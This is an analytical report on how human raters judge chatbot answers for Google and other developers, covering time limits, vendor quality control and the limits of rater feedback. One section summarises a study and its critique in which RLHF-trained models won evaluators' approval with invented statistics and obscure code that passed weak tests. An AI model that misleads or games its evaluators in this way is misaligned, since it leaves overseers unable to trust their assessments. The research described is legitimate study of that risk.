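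*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) reports experiments run in the same year as the Bard guidance. Paid online workers gave 900 texts an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. The texts, most of them written by chatbots and other language models, included news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. A separate group marked whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error, such as repetition, a refusal to answer or a false statement.

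The researchers then used a regression, a statistical method for separating the effects of several factors, to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. False statements and misrepresentations of information in the user's request lowered it much less. These workers had no guidelines for the overall score, so the result shows what people tend to reward without them. Telling these workers that they needn't check facts rigorously would be unlikely to make them care more about accuracy.

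The experiment also gave some workers a text that answered a different prompt from the one on the screen. These texts were irrelevant but no more likely to contain false statements, and the instructions told workers to judge facts regardless of the prompt. Workers still marked them as less factual. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form an early impression of an answer and let it affect every other judgment. If so, Google couldn't fully separate ratings of tone from ratings of accuracy by asking about each on its own.

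To test the effect of confidence directly, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to write in an authoritative or a cautious way. They collected judgments of 1,500 texts and checked 300 of them for each kind of error themselves. Overall, the workers missed factual errors, and they missed more when the writing was assertive. They reported more factual errors in the cautious answers than in the models' normal answers, although the researchers had found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

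Assertive answers also received higher overall scores. The correlation between assertiveness and quality was 0.68, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. This doesn't prove that the confident tone caused the higher scores, because better answers may also sound more confident. The findings also call for caution because the researchers used their own judgments as the standard for what was false, and their models are now old. They think precise instructions, several examples and better training could reduce the problem. Google's raters did get examples, but they learned from "Moonwalker" to be more forgiving.

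More recent work suggests that the difficulty didn't disappear as chatbots improved. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had a model write two long factual answers to each prompt and then planted errors in one. Three people without special expertise judged each pair. They called 18% of the comparisons ties and picked the answer without planted errors in about 77% of the rest.

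Findeis and colleagues did not vary how confident the answers sounded, so their study doesn't repeat the test of assertiveness. They think people may miss a single false statement in a long answer and judge the writing style instead. Under the formula that links comparisons to reward models, a 77% preference for the accurate answer means its reward is about 1.2 higher. If raters only missed errors at random, the reward model would still favour accurate answers, but less strongly. It is more likely to favour an inaccurate answer when that answer is also more confident or better written.

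The study also tried something close to the rigorous fact check that Google's raters could skip. A software tool split each answer into separate claims, searched the web for each, and passed the results to GPT-4o, which acted as the judge. With a simple prompt, GPT-4o agreed with the correct label 63% of the time without the tool and 81% with it. With a more elaborate prompt, which told it to write its own answer first, GPT-4o reached 78% without the tool, and the tool added only 2 points. These results may not carry over to human raters, but they suggest that the instructions matter a good deal and that a judge may find many more errors after working out an answer independently.

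### When Gemini's raters could skip a prompt

By 2024 GlobalLogic was supplying raters for Gemini, some with humanities backgrounds. Hayes Hightower Cooper, a former English teaching assistant, told The Christian Science Monitor that he rated answers on qualities including grammar, clarity and sensitivity. His tasks included questions about the weaknesses of different petri dishes for growing black mould and about whether Rohit Sharma or Virat Kohli was the better cricketer. The chatbot first picked Sharma, citing batting averages, and then Kohli, citing matches won. A rater can judge whether either argument is clear without knowing cricket, but needs some knowledge of it to judge which statistic is the better guide.

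Until December 2024, GlobalLogic raters who lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math) to rate this prompt" were told to "skip this task". The new version reversed this: "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Engadget reported that raters now had to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note that they lacked knowledge of the field.

Techzine lists two remaining exceptions. Raters could skip a task if it was "completely missing information", such as the whole prompt or the whole answer. They could also skip harmful content that they had to sign special consent forms to view.

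Techzine gives the example of a specialised cardiology question going to a rater with no scientific background. The rater can tell whether the answer is readable and on topic, and perhaps whether it contradicts itself, but would probably miss a wrong statement about how two heart medicines interact. This rater would have recorded nothing under the old rule, but now records a partial judgment with a warning attached. The value of that judgment depends on whether anyone downstream uses the warning, which neither the quoted rule nor Google's public replies make clear.

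One worker objected in an internal message that the point of skipping had been "to increase accuracy by giving it to someone better". That would work only if a better-qualified rater was available, and NVIDIA's project provided for this by matching scientific and coding prompts to qualified people. If GlobalLogic had nobody suitable, a skipped prompt might have gone unrated, and Google would have learned least about the questions that were hardest to judge. Raters could also have used the old rule to avoid difficult work. Google made neither argument in its published replies, but they are probably the best case for the change.

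Google's spokesperson Shira McNamara gave a different defence, saying that raters do not review answers only for content but also provide useful feedback on style, format and other factors. Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024) quotes her statement in full. Google also told Engadget that the new wording need not affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters were to judge only the parts they understood.

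This is more convincing for separate scores than for an overall preference. If the form has a box for formatting, the rater can fill it in and leave accuracy unscored. But a rater who must also say which of two answers is better will judge by the parts they understand, so a well-presented wrong answer can win. The trap in Hosking and colleagues' experiment suggests that separate boxes may not solve the problem either, because people's impression of one quality affects how they judge another.

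Google also pointed to FACTS Grounding, a benchmark, or standard set of test questions, that it had released that week. It measures whether a chatbot's answers are accurate to the material it was given and detailed enough to satisfy the user. It resembles the Bard evidence task more than the cardiology case. It can detect when a chatbot misreports a supplied document, but not when a rater without medical training has approved bad advice that came from the chatbot's own memory.

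Android Authority found Google's explanation largely believable but doubted it would satisfy people already suspicious of AI. The site also thought the change at least felt like lowering standards to get more data. Without figures on how often raters had skipped prompts, or on how good their partial ratings were, outsiders can't tell whether the new rule made the data worse. The rule may not have lasted long, since Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, a later article on GlobalLogic's raters, describes guidelines that changed rapidly.

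### What counted when raters compared Gemini with Claude

TechCrunch also reported in December 2024 on comparisons of Gemini with Claude, for which Google paid people to read and judge the answers. Techzine's *Google uses Anthropic’s Claude to improve Gemini AI* contrasts this with the usual practice of running competing models through the same benchmark.

Several outlets summarised TechCrunch's report, each giving different examples of the rating criteria. Ammon News' *Google is using Anthropic's Claude to improve its Gemini AI* lists accuracy, truthfulness and verbosity. The Decoder mentions truthfulness and comprehensiveness, and ITdaily's *Google uses Claude from Anthropic to improve Gemini AI* mentions truthfulness and safety. All three include truthfulness, so Google's raters were explicitly required to consider whether answers were true, and they had more time to do so than the shortest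 Bard tasks allowed.

Some of these criteria conflict. A longer answer may be more comprehensive, but a rater could mark it down as wordy. The summaries do not cover how raters were to balance the two, or whether they should treat a false statement as worse than an omission. Those priorities would affect the result more than the list of criteria does. OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT, for example, used the same three criteria for training and evaluation but prioritized them differently.

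The two chatbots differed most on safety. In messages that ITdaily describes, workers noted that Gemini had sometimes produced explicit content, which counted as a serious safety violation, in response to prompts that Claude had declined to answer. A refusal contains nothing false or explicit, but it is also the least comprehensive answer possible. Hosking and colleagues found that refusals lowered the overall scores people gave more than any other fault did, though they counted only refusals of reasonable requests. To score Claude's refusal fairly, a rater therefore first has to decide whether a chatbot should have answered the prompt.

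## How much time raters were given

The time raters have for each task affects how carefully they can apply their instructions. Published figures range from three minutes to half an hour, but they don't all measure the same thing, and some come from workers' recollections rather than documents.

### Limits, minimums, targets and caps on pay

A time limit is the longest a rater may spend on one task, and a minimum time is the shortest. A vendor might set a minimum to stop raters from clicking through tasks without thinking, but this can't guarantee careful work, because a rater who finishes early may just wait for the time to pass.

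An average-speed target covers many tasks at once. Suppose a vendor expects 12 tasks an hour, or one every five minutes. A rater who spends 16 minutes on a difficult answer can still meet the target by finishing the other 11 tasks in four minutes each. Raters can use the time they save on easy tasks for hard ones, but a rater who gets several hard tasks in a row falls behind.

Under a cap on paid time, raters can keep working past a set limit but aren't paid for the extra time. The effect depends on wages, which were low at Appen. Michigan Public (2023) reported that Appen's Google raters got their first raise in January 2023, to $14 or $14.50 an hour, after earning roughly $10 to $13. If a vendor paid a rater $14 an hour but counted only three minutes of a task that took six, the rater would in effect earn $7 an hour. None of the figures below is clearly a cap of this kind, though reports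 that raters get "up to" a certain number of minutes could be describing one.

### Where the figures come from

The shortest deadline for auditing Bard's answers, three minutes, is well supported because it appears in documents that workers shared with Bloomberg. Alba's Bloomberg article does not give a typical deadline. Chang's summary of the article for the labour law site OnLabor attributes the tight timing to workers' reports and doesn't mention the documents.

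The Bee Pollination guidelines on Scribd require at least 15 minutes for a rewrite. This figure also comes from a document, though its origin is unconfirmed. It applies to writers, who have to find faults in the old answer and write a new one, so it isn't directly comparable with Google's figure, which is a fifth as long.

The Decoder reports that raters comparing Gemini with Claude had up to 30 minutes per prompt. Its summary cites internal documents that TechCrunch obtained, and that number probably comes from them, but the summary doesn't give a source for the figure.

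Workers described shorter limits the following year. Varsha Bansal interviewed ten current and former GlobalLogic employees for a Guardian article, which the sociologist Antonio Casilli, who is quoted in it, reposted in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (casilli.fr, 2025). One rater, who worked on several versions of Gemini, joined GlobalLogic in early 2024. About six months later, her time limit per task went from 30 minutes to 15. In that time she had to read, check and rate answers of about 500 words each, sometimes more. She began to doubt the quality of her work.

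Her time limit would therefore have dropped before TechCrunch reported the 30-minute limit in December 2024. Both accounts can be true, because GlobalLogic's raters worked on many projects and Google may have allowed more time for comparisons with a rival. But evidently not everyone who rated Gemini had a 30-minute limit.

Rachael Sawyer, a technical writer from Texas, had 10 minutes for each task and dozens of tasks a day. She told Bansal that the pressure had led to anxiety and panic attacks. Her job had shifted towards moderating violent and sexual material, so the 10-minute limit may not have applied to raters who mainly checked facts.

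Rebecca Jackson-Artis had no time limit when she joined GlobalLogic in autumn 2024 to work on Magi, a Google shopping search product. Managers told her that quality mattered more than quantity. Days later they told her the opposite, and team leaders began asking why she had spent an hour on one task. After two months a supervisor asked her to "just get the numbers done". By then she was also entering information herself, including details of chemotherapy for bladder cancer, in which she had no expertise.

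As her experience shows, supervisors can enforce a pace even when a manual sets no time limit, so the lack of a limit is weak evidence that raters could take their time. Accenture's writers on Bard faced a similar demand in 2023. People familiar with the work told Alba that the writers' job was to file as many creative responses as possible each day.

GlobalLogic declined to comment on Bansal's article. Google's statement to her covers who employs the raters and how Google uses their ratings, but not the timers.

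| Figure | What it measures | Work | Period | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As short as 3 minutes | Time limit | Some Bard tasks | 2023 | Documents that Bloomberg saw |
| At least 15 minutes | Minimum time | Bee Pollination rewrites | Unconfirmed | Document of unconfirmed origin |
| Up to 30 minutes | Time limit, or possibly a cap on paid time | Comparisons of Gemini with Claude | Late 2024 | Probably documents that TechCrunch saw |
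| 30 minutes, later 15 | Time limit | Rating Gemini | 2024 | One rater's account |
| 10 minutes | Time limit | Rating and moderating Google's AI output | 2024–2025 | Sawyer's account |
| No limit, then pressure to speed up | Informal speed target | Magi shopping search | From autumn 2024 | Jackson-Artis's account |

### Ed Stackhouse and the pace at Appen

Ed Stackhouse, an Appen rater, warned Congress in May 2023 that the pace of the work could make Bard dangerous. He sent the warning in a letter to a Senate hearing on rules for artificial intelligence, two months before Alba reported the three-minute deadlines.

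He later told Alba that some kind of AI was also sending raters warnings when they worked slowly. He and other workers believed that an automated system graded them, but they didn't know how it worked.

Google disputed that AI automatically flagged workers for exceeding time targets and said Appen handled all performance reviews. Appen did not respond. Google's denial doesn't rule out that Appen set time targets, or that simpler software checked raters' times against them. Workers can't tell what kind of program sent an automatic warning, so Stackhouse could have described the warnings correctly but mistakenly attributed them to AI.

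It is also unclear who chose the three-minute limit. Google said its suppliers decide workers' hours and which tasks to assign, which would make Appen responsible for the pace. But Google was the client, and a client can influence the pace through the price it pays and the amount of work it orders.

Stackhouse was one of the six workers Appen dismissed and soon took back. Alphabet Workers Union's *Huge Win for Google Workers Union* (2023) dates the dismissal notices to 31 May, while Alba puts them in June. According to the union, the workers received a copy of an unsigned non-disclosure agreement minutes before they lost their jobs. Appen blamed business conditions, although it had just sent them several emails offering bonuses for longer hours on AI tasks. Michelle Curtis, another of the six, said the company was also desperate to hire.

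The Alphabet Workers Union filed its complaint with the labour board on 14 June and named Google and Appen as joint employers, a label Google rejects. In its announcement, *Workers Behind Google Search & Bard Results Illegally Fired for Speaking Out* (2023), the union also alleges that the workers faced a ban on discussing the dismissals in public and threats that their wages might fall if they unionised. Appen reversed the dismissals on 23 June and promised back pay.

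The quick reversal makes the official reason for the dismissals look weak. It doesn't prove that Appen broke the law, since the company may have wanted to avoid a long dispute. It also doesn't settle whether raters had too little time, which is easier to judge by comparing the time limits with the amount of text they had to read.

### How much checking fits into three minutes

If T is the time limit in minutes, W is the number of words in the task and v is the rater's reading speed in words per minute, the time left after reading is

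T − W/v

A rater comparing two 300-word answers to a 50-word prompt, for example, has 650 words to read. At 238 words a minute, a commonly used average for adults reading English silently, reading everything once would take about 2 minutes 44 seconds. A three-minute limit would leave about 16 seconds to search the web, compare the answers and fill in the form.

The result depends on the assumed reading speed. A rater who reads 200 words a minute needs 3 minutes 15 seconds and misses the deadline, while one who reads 300 words a minute finishes with 50 seconds left.

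Raters may not need to read every word. A glance would be enough to reject the list that repeated "WOKE" 42 times. But the calculation leaves out the time it takes to open a source or consult the instructions, which Alba calls convoluted. It also assumes two fairly long answers, and Alba doesn't describe the length or format of the three-minute tasks. A rater judging a single 100-word answer would have more than two and a half minutes left after reading it.

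The table applies the same formula to the rater whose timer fell from 30 minutes to 15, assuming she compared two 500-word answers to a 50-word prompt.

| Task | Time limit | Reading time | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 650 words | 3 minutes | 2 min 44 s | 16 s |
| 1,050 words | 15 minutes | 4 min 25 s | 10 min 35 s |
| 1,050 words | 30 minutes | 4 min 25 s | 25 min 35 s |

Halving the limit from 30 minutes to 15 cuts the time for checking by about 59%, because reading takes just as long. If it takes a minute to look up one claim, the rater could check about 25 claims under the longer limit and 10 under the shorter one. Two detailed answers could easily contain 40 claims, so even 30 minutes wouldn't be enough to check them all.

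Google decided not to require rigorous fact checks. Raters with a three-minute deadline often couldn't have done one anyway, so requiring it would have changed few of their ratings unless Google had also allowed more time.

### An experiment with hurried evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how often people accept a wrong answer when they have three to ten minutes to check it, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They wanted to know whether RLHF, which trains a model to earn high scores from a reward model, could unintentionally make the model's errors harder to spot.

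One part of the experiment used QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages. For each question, a model chose between a right answer and a tempting wrong one, and wrote an argument for its choice. The evaluators saw the question, the passage, both options and the model's argument. They had three minutes to decide which option was right. The researchers hired the 35 evaluators through the freelance site Upwork. All were native English speakers, and most were teachers, writers, editors or students.

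The other part used APPS, a set of programming problems. Ten students with Python experience had 10 minutes to decide whether a model's program was correct, and they could run it on their own test cases. In both parts, the researchers compared judgments of a model's work before and after RLHF, using 250 questions from each dataset. The evaluators didn't know which version they were judging.

The researchers trained the QuALITY model separately with two reward models. One had learned from people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other from general preferences recorded by users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. For programming there weren't enough human judgments to train a reward model, so the researchers rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. They did this to imitate evaluators, who tended to write only two or three simple tests.

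The next table shows how often evaluators accepted a wrong output. It covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, to keep the comparison fair.

| Task | Source of the reward | Time limit | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | After RLHF | Rise, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Judgments of similar arguments | 3 minutes | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 |
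| QuALITY | Chatbot Arena preferences | 3 minutes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 |
| APPS | Two easiest tests | 10 minutes | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 |

After RLHF, the evaluators caught fewer than half of the wrong answers on QuALITY. Overall, they approved the models' work more often than before, although the models had barely become more accurate.

Their comments help explain why. Before RLHF, the model often undermined its own wrong answers, for instance by first defending one option and then choosing the other. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and the evidence it invented was more convincing. In one case, it supported a wrong answer with made-up economic statistics, and an evaluator cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing. The programs it wrote also became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. One program passed every test an evaluator wrote but only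 26.8% of the full set.

The evaluators don't seem to have become lazier. On QuALITY they used the full three minutes for both versions. On APPS they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, an average of 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests.

The experiment doesn't show how many of these mistakes came from haste, because every evaluator on a given task had the same time limit. People working without a limit found the right answers in QuALITY, but they weren't judging a model's arguments, so their results don't show how well the evaluators would have done with more time.

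Two of the three models were not trained directly on hurried judgments. The people whose judgments trained the first QuALITY reward model had no time limit, and the programming reward was automatic. The Chatbot Arena preferences may well have been hasty, since Wen and colleagues write that such feedback often comes from anonymous users who spend only a minute or so on it. The researchers imposed time limits only when they tested the finished models, so their results bear most directly on evaluation, which is what Google says it uses its ratings for. A developer that uses ratings to evaluate a chatbot could see approval rise and conclude that the chatbot had improved when it had only become more persuasive.

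### How well the experiment matches raters' work

The three-minute limit was realistic in that it matched the shortest Bard deadline, but the amount of reading was probably very different. A QuALITY passage has about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or roughly 3,750 English words, which take nearly 16 minutes to read at 238 words a minute. An evaluator with three minutes could read less than a fifth of the passage and had to search for the relevant lines.

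Bard's evidence task is the closest match to the QuALITY task, because raters had to compare sentences with sources. A rater with three minutes to check a long web page had much the same problem as an evaluator on QuALITY, though a rater whose source was a short paragraph could read it all. Google's helpfulness task is a weaker match, because raters didn't have a passage that contained the answer. The guidelines also allowed them to overlook small errors, whereas Wen and colleagues' evaluators had to decide only whether an answer was right.

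The QuALITY setting is a poor match for the longer Gemini tasks. A rater with 15 minutes for two 500-word answers can read both and look up several facts, and one with 30 minutes can do much more. Sawyer's 10 minutes equal the experiment's limit for programming, but moderating violent content takes different skills from finding a bug. The experiment's results may well be too optimistic for Gemini raters who judged code without knowing how to program, since its evaluators were experienced. Bee Pollination's minimum applies to writers and has no counterpart in the experiment.

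Incentives differed as well. On QuALITY, Wen and colleagues paid $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one, and had already removed applicants who did badly in training. Google's raters mostly described pressure to work fast. Given the same text and the same three minutes, Google's raters would probably have caught fewer errors than Wen's.

### Problems with how the models were trained

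The main criticism of the experiment concerns the training that came before the human evaluation. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the QuALITY reward models were given only the question, the two options and the model's argument, without the passage. The reward models therefore had little basis for rewarding the right answer and could mainly reward arguments that sounded good.

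The model in training didn't see most of the passage either, because the code cut it off after a few hundred tokens. The critics used GPT-4o to estimate that 86–88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. When they re-ran the training, the model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. Since it couldn't learn to answer correctly, the best way to raise its reward was to become more persuasive.

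The critics then repeated the version that used Chatbot Arena preferences, but gave both models the full passage. They also switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, while accuracy in the original experiment had stayed near 50%.

To separate the effects of these changes, the critics used the shortened passages again with the newer model. Accuracy again stayed close to chance, which suggests the missing text explains much of the difference. But the model's accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose, so the newer model or its reasoning must have mattered too. The critics had limited computing power and did not test those two changes separately.

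Wen's team replied that the limited information was part of the design, because people who evaluate answers in practice don't always see everything either. That defence is somewhat persuasive for a rater who has three minutes to check a long source and may end up judging an argument largely on how it sounds. It doesn't explain why the model answering the questions was given so little of the passage. The critics also point out that the paper never mentions these restrictions.

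The criticism is weaker for programming. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut off because they exceeded the model's input limit, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the programming training or any of the tests with people. They accept that training on human approval can teach models to mislead, but think the effect is smaller than originally reported.

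Their objections apply mostly to the rise in accepted errors. On QuALITY, evaluators who had the passage in front of them accepted 41–47% of the wrong answers before RLHF began, so flaws in that training can't have caused those mistakes. To test whether the time limit did, researchers would need to show the same answers to people given 3, 15 and 30 minutes.

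## What happens between the instructions and the model

Even a complete set of project guidelines describes only the data a developer asked for. The data that reaches the model also depends on who does the work, which submissions the vendor accepts, which workers it removes, and how the developer combines and uses the remaining ratings.

### Hiring and training workers

Raters on Bard told Alba that they had minimal training, and the complaint extends beyond Google's suppliers. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a Communications Workers of America report on US data workers, lists inadequate training and unclear evaluation metrics among their problems. A rater who doesn't know how the vendor measures good work has to guess which parts of a long manual matter most.

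The person who passed the vendor's entry test may not be the one doing the rating. Business Insider's *AI training is booming* found at least 100 Facebook groups that illicitly sold access to real and fake accounts for AI training work. Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after the reporters flagged them. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts and an advertisement with a screenshot of a dashboard from Outlier, which Scale AI owns. The vendors ban resale, but a buyer who isn't caught takes over the account's qualifications and perhaps a record of good work.

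Scale says it verifies identities, takes steps to prevent fraud and, on certain projects, uses a tool that records time spent and screen activity, according to The Straits Times' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers*. Scale gave this account after the privacy group noyb complained to regulators in four European countries that Outlier illegally monitored more than 900,000 freelancers. Scale called the claims unfounded and said workers opt in to the tool and switch it on themselves. Unlike a finished rating, a screen recording could show whether a rater opened a source before judging an answer, but it wouldn't show whether the rater used a chatbot on a phone.

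### Automatic checks in Bee Pollination

Vendors can also check work as it comes in. The Bee Pollination guidelines, whose author and client remain unconfirmed, describe software that alerts writers to text that looks machine-written, rewrites that are too close to the original answer, and phrases typical of chatbots.

An alert can either block a submission until the writer changes it or show a warning that the writer can dismiss. A block is harder to ignore, but it does more damage when the software is wrong, because an honest writer then has to alter good text to get paid. A warning avoids that problem but relies on the writer's honesty.

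The alert for close rewrites makes it harder for writers to collect the full fee for changing one word in every answer, but it can also conflict with good editing. Suppose the only fault in a 60-word answer is a wrong year. The best correction changes one word and leaves about 98% of the text as it was. If the software blocked rewrites that similar to the original, the writer would have to rephrase sentences that needed no work, and might introduce a new mistake.

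A list of typical chatbot phrases is easy to apply but also easy to evade, since a writer can delete the phrases and submit the rest of the chatbot's text. Software that judges the whole text is harder to fool this way, but it sometimes mislabels human writing as machine-written. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang and colleagues tested several detectors on essays that people had written for an English exam, and on average the detectors labelled more than half of them machine-written. Those detectors are old now, but the result still matters for vendors that recruit around the world, because a similar bias would affect much of their workforce.

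These alerts detect various kinds of copying, but none of them checks whether an answer is true. A writer could invent a dose for lisinopril in original, natural prose without setting off an alert.

### Human review

People have to catch the errors that software misses. Business Insider's *Inside the OpenAI project where freelancers train ChatGPT* (2026) describes an unusually extensive review process on Project Stagecraft, which the vendor Handshake AI runs for OpenAI. About 3,000 to 4,000 freelancers have worked on it, for at least $50 an hour. They write realistic tasks from their own occupations, such as building a payroll spreadsheet for theatre musicians from a union agreement. Each submission gets two reviews at Handshake, one by an expert in the field, and then a third by OpenAI.

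This arrangement should catch more mistakes than a single check by a generalist. But the work is specialised and fairly well paid, so the arrangement is weak evidence of how vendors review three-minute ratings. Reading a three-minute task a second time could easily cost as much as the task itself, which gives a vendor good reason to review only a sample.

On other OpenAI projects, reviewers spend part of their time looking for AI use. Cox reports that the signs include repeated words, certain punctuation habits and very fast work. The rules tell reviewers to judge the overall pattern, not a single clue, which is sensible because many people repeat words and some work quickly without AI. One contractor said that when reviewers post examples in Slack channels and ask whether they are AI, the answer is usually yes. Reviewers probably post only the suspicious cases, so this doesn't mean most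 of the work is machine-written.

Vendors can also penalize workers for being slow. Five contractors described sudden suspensions in Business Insider's *Some contractors who worked on OpenAI projects say Handshake AI is withholding thousands of dollars in pay*. Handshake's stated reasons for suspensions included task times above its benchmarks, discrepancies in workers' credentials and work done outside the United States. A careful worker who looks up every claim may therefore look worse in the vendor's records than one who guesses and finishes in the usual time.

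### Scale's lists of good and bad workers

Business Insider reported in June 2025 that the project files Scale left open included a spreadsheet called "Good and Bad Folks", which sorted dozens of workers into those with high-quality work and those suspected of cheating. Another file listed suspected cheaters whom Scale wanted to move, and a third named nearly 1,000 people whom Scale had mistakenly banned from its platforms.

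The lists are good evidence that Scale tried to enforce its rules, but much weaker evidence of how many workers broke them, because the workers listed were only suspected of cheating and nobody outside Scale knows how it chose the names. Moving a suspected cheater to another project may also just move the bad work there, unless that project has closer supervision.

The number of mistaken bans is hard to interpret without the total number of bans, which Business Insider's report doesn't give. If Scale had banned 2,000 people, about half of those decisions would have been wrong. If it had banned 20,000, the error rate would have been about 5%. The list does suggest that Scale went back and looked for its mistakes. Handshake, by contrast, told one contractor it accused of breaking the rules that its decision was final and that "There is no appeal process."

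A fairly accurate check can still wrongly flag many people when most workers are honest. Suppose 100 of 1,000 workers cheat, and a check catches 80% of cheaters but also flags 5% of honest workers. It flags 80 cheaters and 45 honest workers, so 36% of those flagged are honest. If the vendor removes everyone flagged, the share of cheaters falls from 10% to about 2% and the data improves, but 45 honest people lose their work.

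This trade-off helps the buyer and harms honest workers. It may also hurt the buyer if the check removes people with a particular background or writing style, because the remaining raters' judgments will be less varied.

### Inc.'s report on Scale's work for Google

The most serious allegations about compliance concern Bulba Experts, a Scale programme that supplied training data for Google's AI. Inc. magazine obtained internal documents about the programme and published its findings in June 2025. Landymore summarises them in detail in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*. He describes the troubled period as 11 months between March 2023 and April 2024, although those dates are about 13 months apart.

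Scale was supposed to staff the programme with experts, but according to the documents, contributors flooded it with what Scale called spam, including "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes". A former queue manager who was in charge of approving contributors' work at Remotasks, a Scale platform, told Inc. that clients required certain degrees but nobody verified them. The manager also said that a Scale team had once "dumped 800 spammers" into the manager's group, where they spammed every task. Former contractors said that Scale still paid many spammers, and that some of those it caught came back by using a VPN to disguise their location.

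Scale's countermeasures were blunt. It advised supervisors to run submissions through ZeroGPT, a program marketed as a detector of machine-written text. In memos and guidelines, it also called for rejecting or removing contributors from particular countries, including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. Banning a whole country shuts out honest workers along with spammers, and it may well have encouraged the trade in accounts from permitted countries.

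Scale told Inc. that the story was full of inaccuracies and that the documents showed it had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers". Much of Inc.'s evidence is compatible with that reply, because warnings about spam also show that someone was trying to stop it. Suppose 30 of every 100 submissions were spam and Scale caught 27 of them. Workers would have seen a serious spam problem, but only three of the 73 submissions Google received, or about 4%, would have been spam.

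The dispute is therefore about how much bad work Scale caught. The former queue manager said there were too few people to track down the spammers. This is direct testimony against the rebuttal, but it comes from one part of the programme. Neither side has published the share of bad work in the finished data. Landymore wonders whether gibberish from the programme explains some of the faults in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, but he offers no evidence.

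Growth seems to have strained Scale's screening elsewhere too. Scale said that responses to another project, Bulba Ice, had overwhelmed it, Inc. (2024) reported. A vendor that recruits thousands of people quickly has less time to check each one, and large clients want their data fast.

### Measured rates of AI use

*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) is the best-known early measurement of how many crowd workers use language models, a figure that reports of spam and dismissals don't give. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to summarise medical abstracts. They recorded keystrokes and pasting, and trained software to tell ChatGPT's summaries from human ones. They estimated that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model.

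The sample was only a few dozen summaries, and ChatGPT summarises well. Summarising is also a writing task, so the figure doesn't apply to raters who choose between two answers. The result is still striking for its time, because ChatGPT was only about six months old.

*Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, a follow-up study by Veselovsky and colleagues, tested ways to stop workers from using language models to write summaries. Around 30% used one when given no instructions about it. Asking them not to and making it harder, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut this by about half. The summaries from language models were good but resembled one another. Workers asked to avoid the models left out more of the essential keywords. A vendor that enforces a ban may therefore get more human-written text, but of slightly lower quality.

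In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (2025), Zhang, Xu and Alvero surveyed people on an online research platform, and 34% said they had used a language model to help answer open-ended survey questions. People may hide such use, so the true share could be higher. The three studies used different methods but produced similar figures, so it is hard to dismiss the first result as specific to one website.

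None of them measured AI use at annotation vendors, which can dismiss workers for it and have more ways to watch them. One OpenAI contractor told Cox that in a group of thousands there were "tons that have been caught". Another admitted to using AI and shared what looked like a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of their work. This contractor said they had felt no joy in the job and needed "a little boost". These accounts show that the ban doesn't stop everyone, but "tons" among thousands could mean 2% or 20%.

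Chatbot use is harder to detect in ratings than in writing. If a rater asks a chatbot which answer is better and clicks on its choice, the rating itself contains no text to examine. Only the written justification, the time taken or a screen recording might reveal what happened, and a rater who knows about those checks can wait a few minutes and reword the explanation.

### What averaging can repair

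Some raters don't try to follow the instructions. A contractor who has trained models for various companies told Cox that they sometimes chose answers at random and sometimes picked the worst one as sabotage. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, because hundreds of others were rating too.

A simple calculation mostly supports that doubt. Suppose a careful rater picks the better answer with probability p, and a share f of the pool chooses at random. A rater drawn from the pool then picks the better answer with probability

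(1 − f) × p + f/2

The table compares random choice with sabotage by the same share of raters, with p set at 0.8 and f at 0.1. The last column gives the difference in reward that a model would learn from single ratings, calculated with the Bradley–Terry formula.

| Pool of raters | One rater picks the better answer | Majority of three picks it | Difference in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| All careful | 80% | 90% | 1.39 |
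| 10% choose at random | 77% | 87% | 1.21 |
| 10% always pick the worse answer | 72% | 81% | 0.94 |

Raters who click at random weaken the training signal a little. Raters who deliberately choose the worse answer weaken it more, but the signal still favors the better answer. A majority vote of three raters does about as well as one careful rater, even when the pool includes saboteurs.

Taking the majority answer of three raters works only if they err independently. If all three consult the same chatbot and it rates a fluent but false answer highest, they will all choose the wrong answer, and their agreement will make it look reliable. The same applies when all three follow an instruction to overlook small errors. Combining ratings removes many careless errors but leaves the guidelines' biases in place, so the written rules may matter more after filtering than before.

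Filters that select for agreement can also discard the most careful judgment. NVIDIA kept the three most similar judgments of each pair of answers. If four raters slightly prefer answer A and a fifth strongly prefers B, this filter removes the fifth rater's judgment. That rater may have given a bad rating on purpose, or may be the only one who looked up a claim and found it false.

### Does Google train its models on these ratings?

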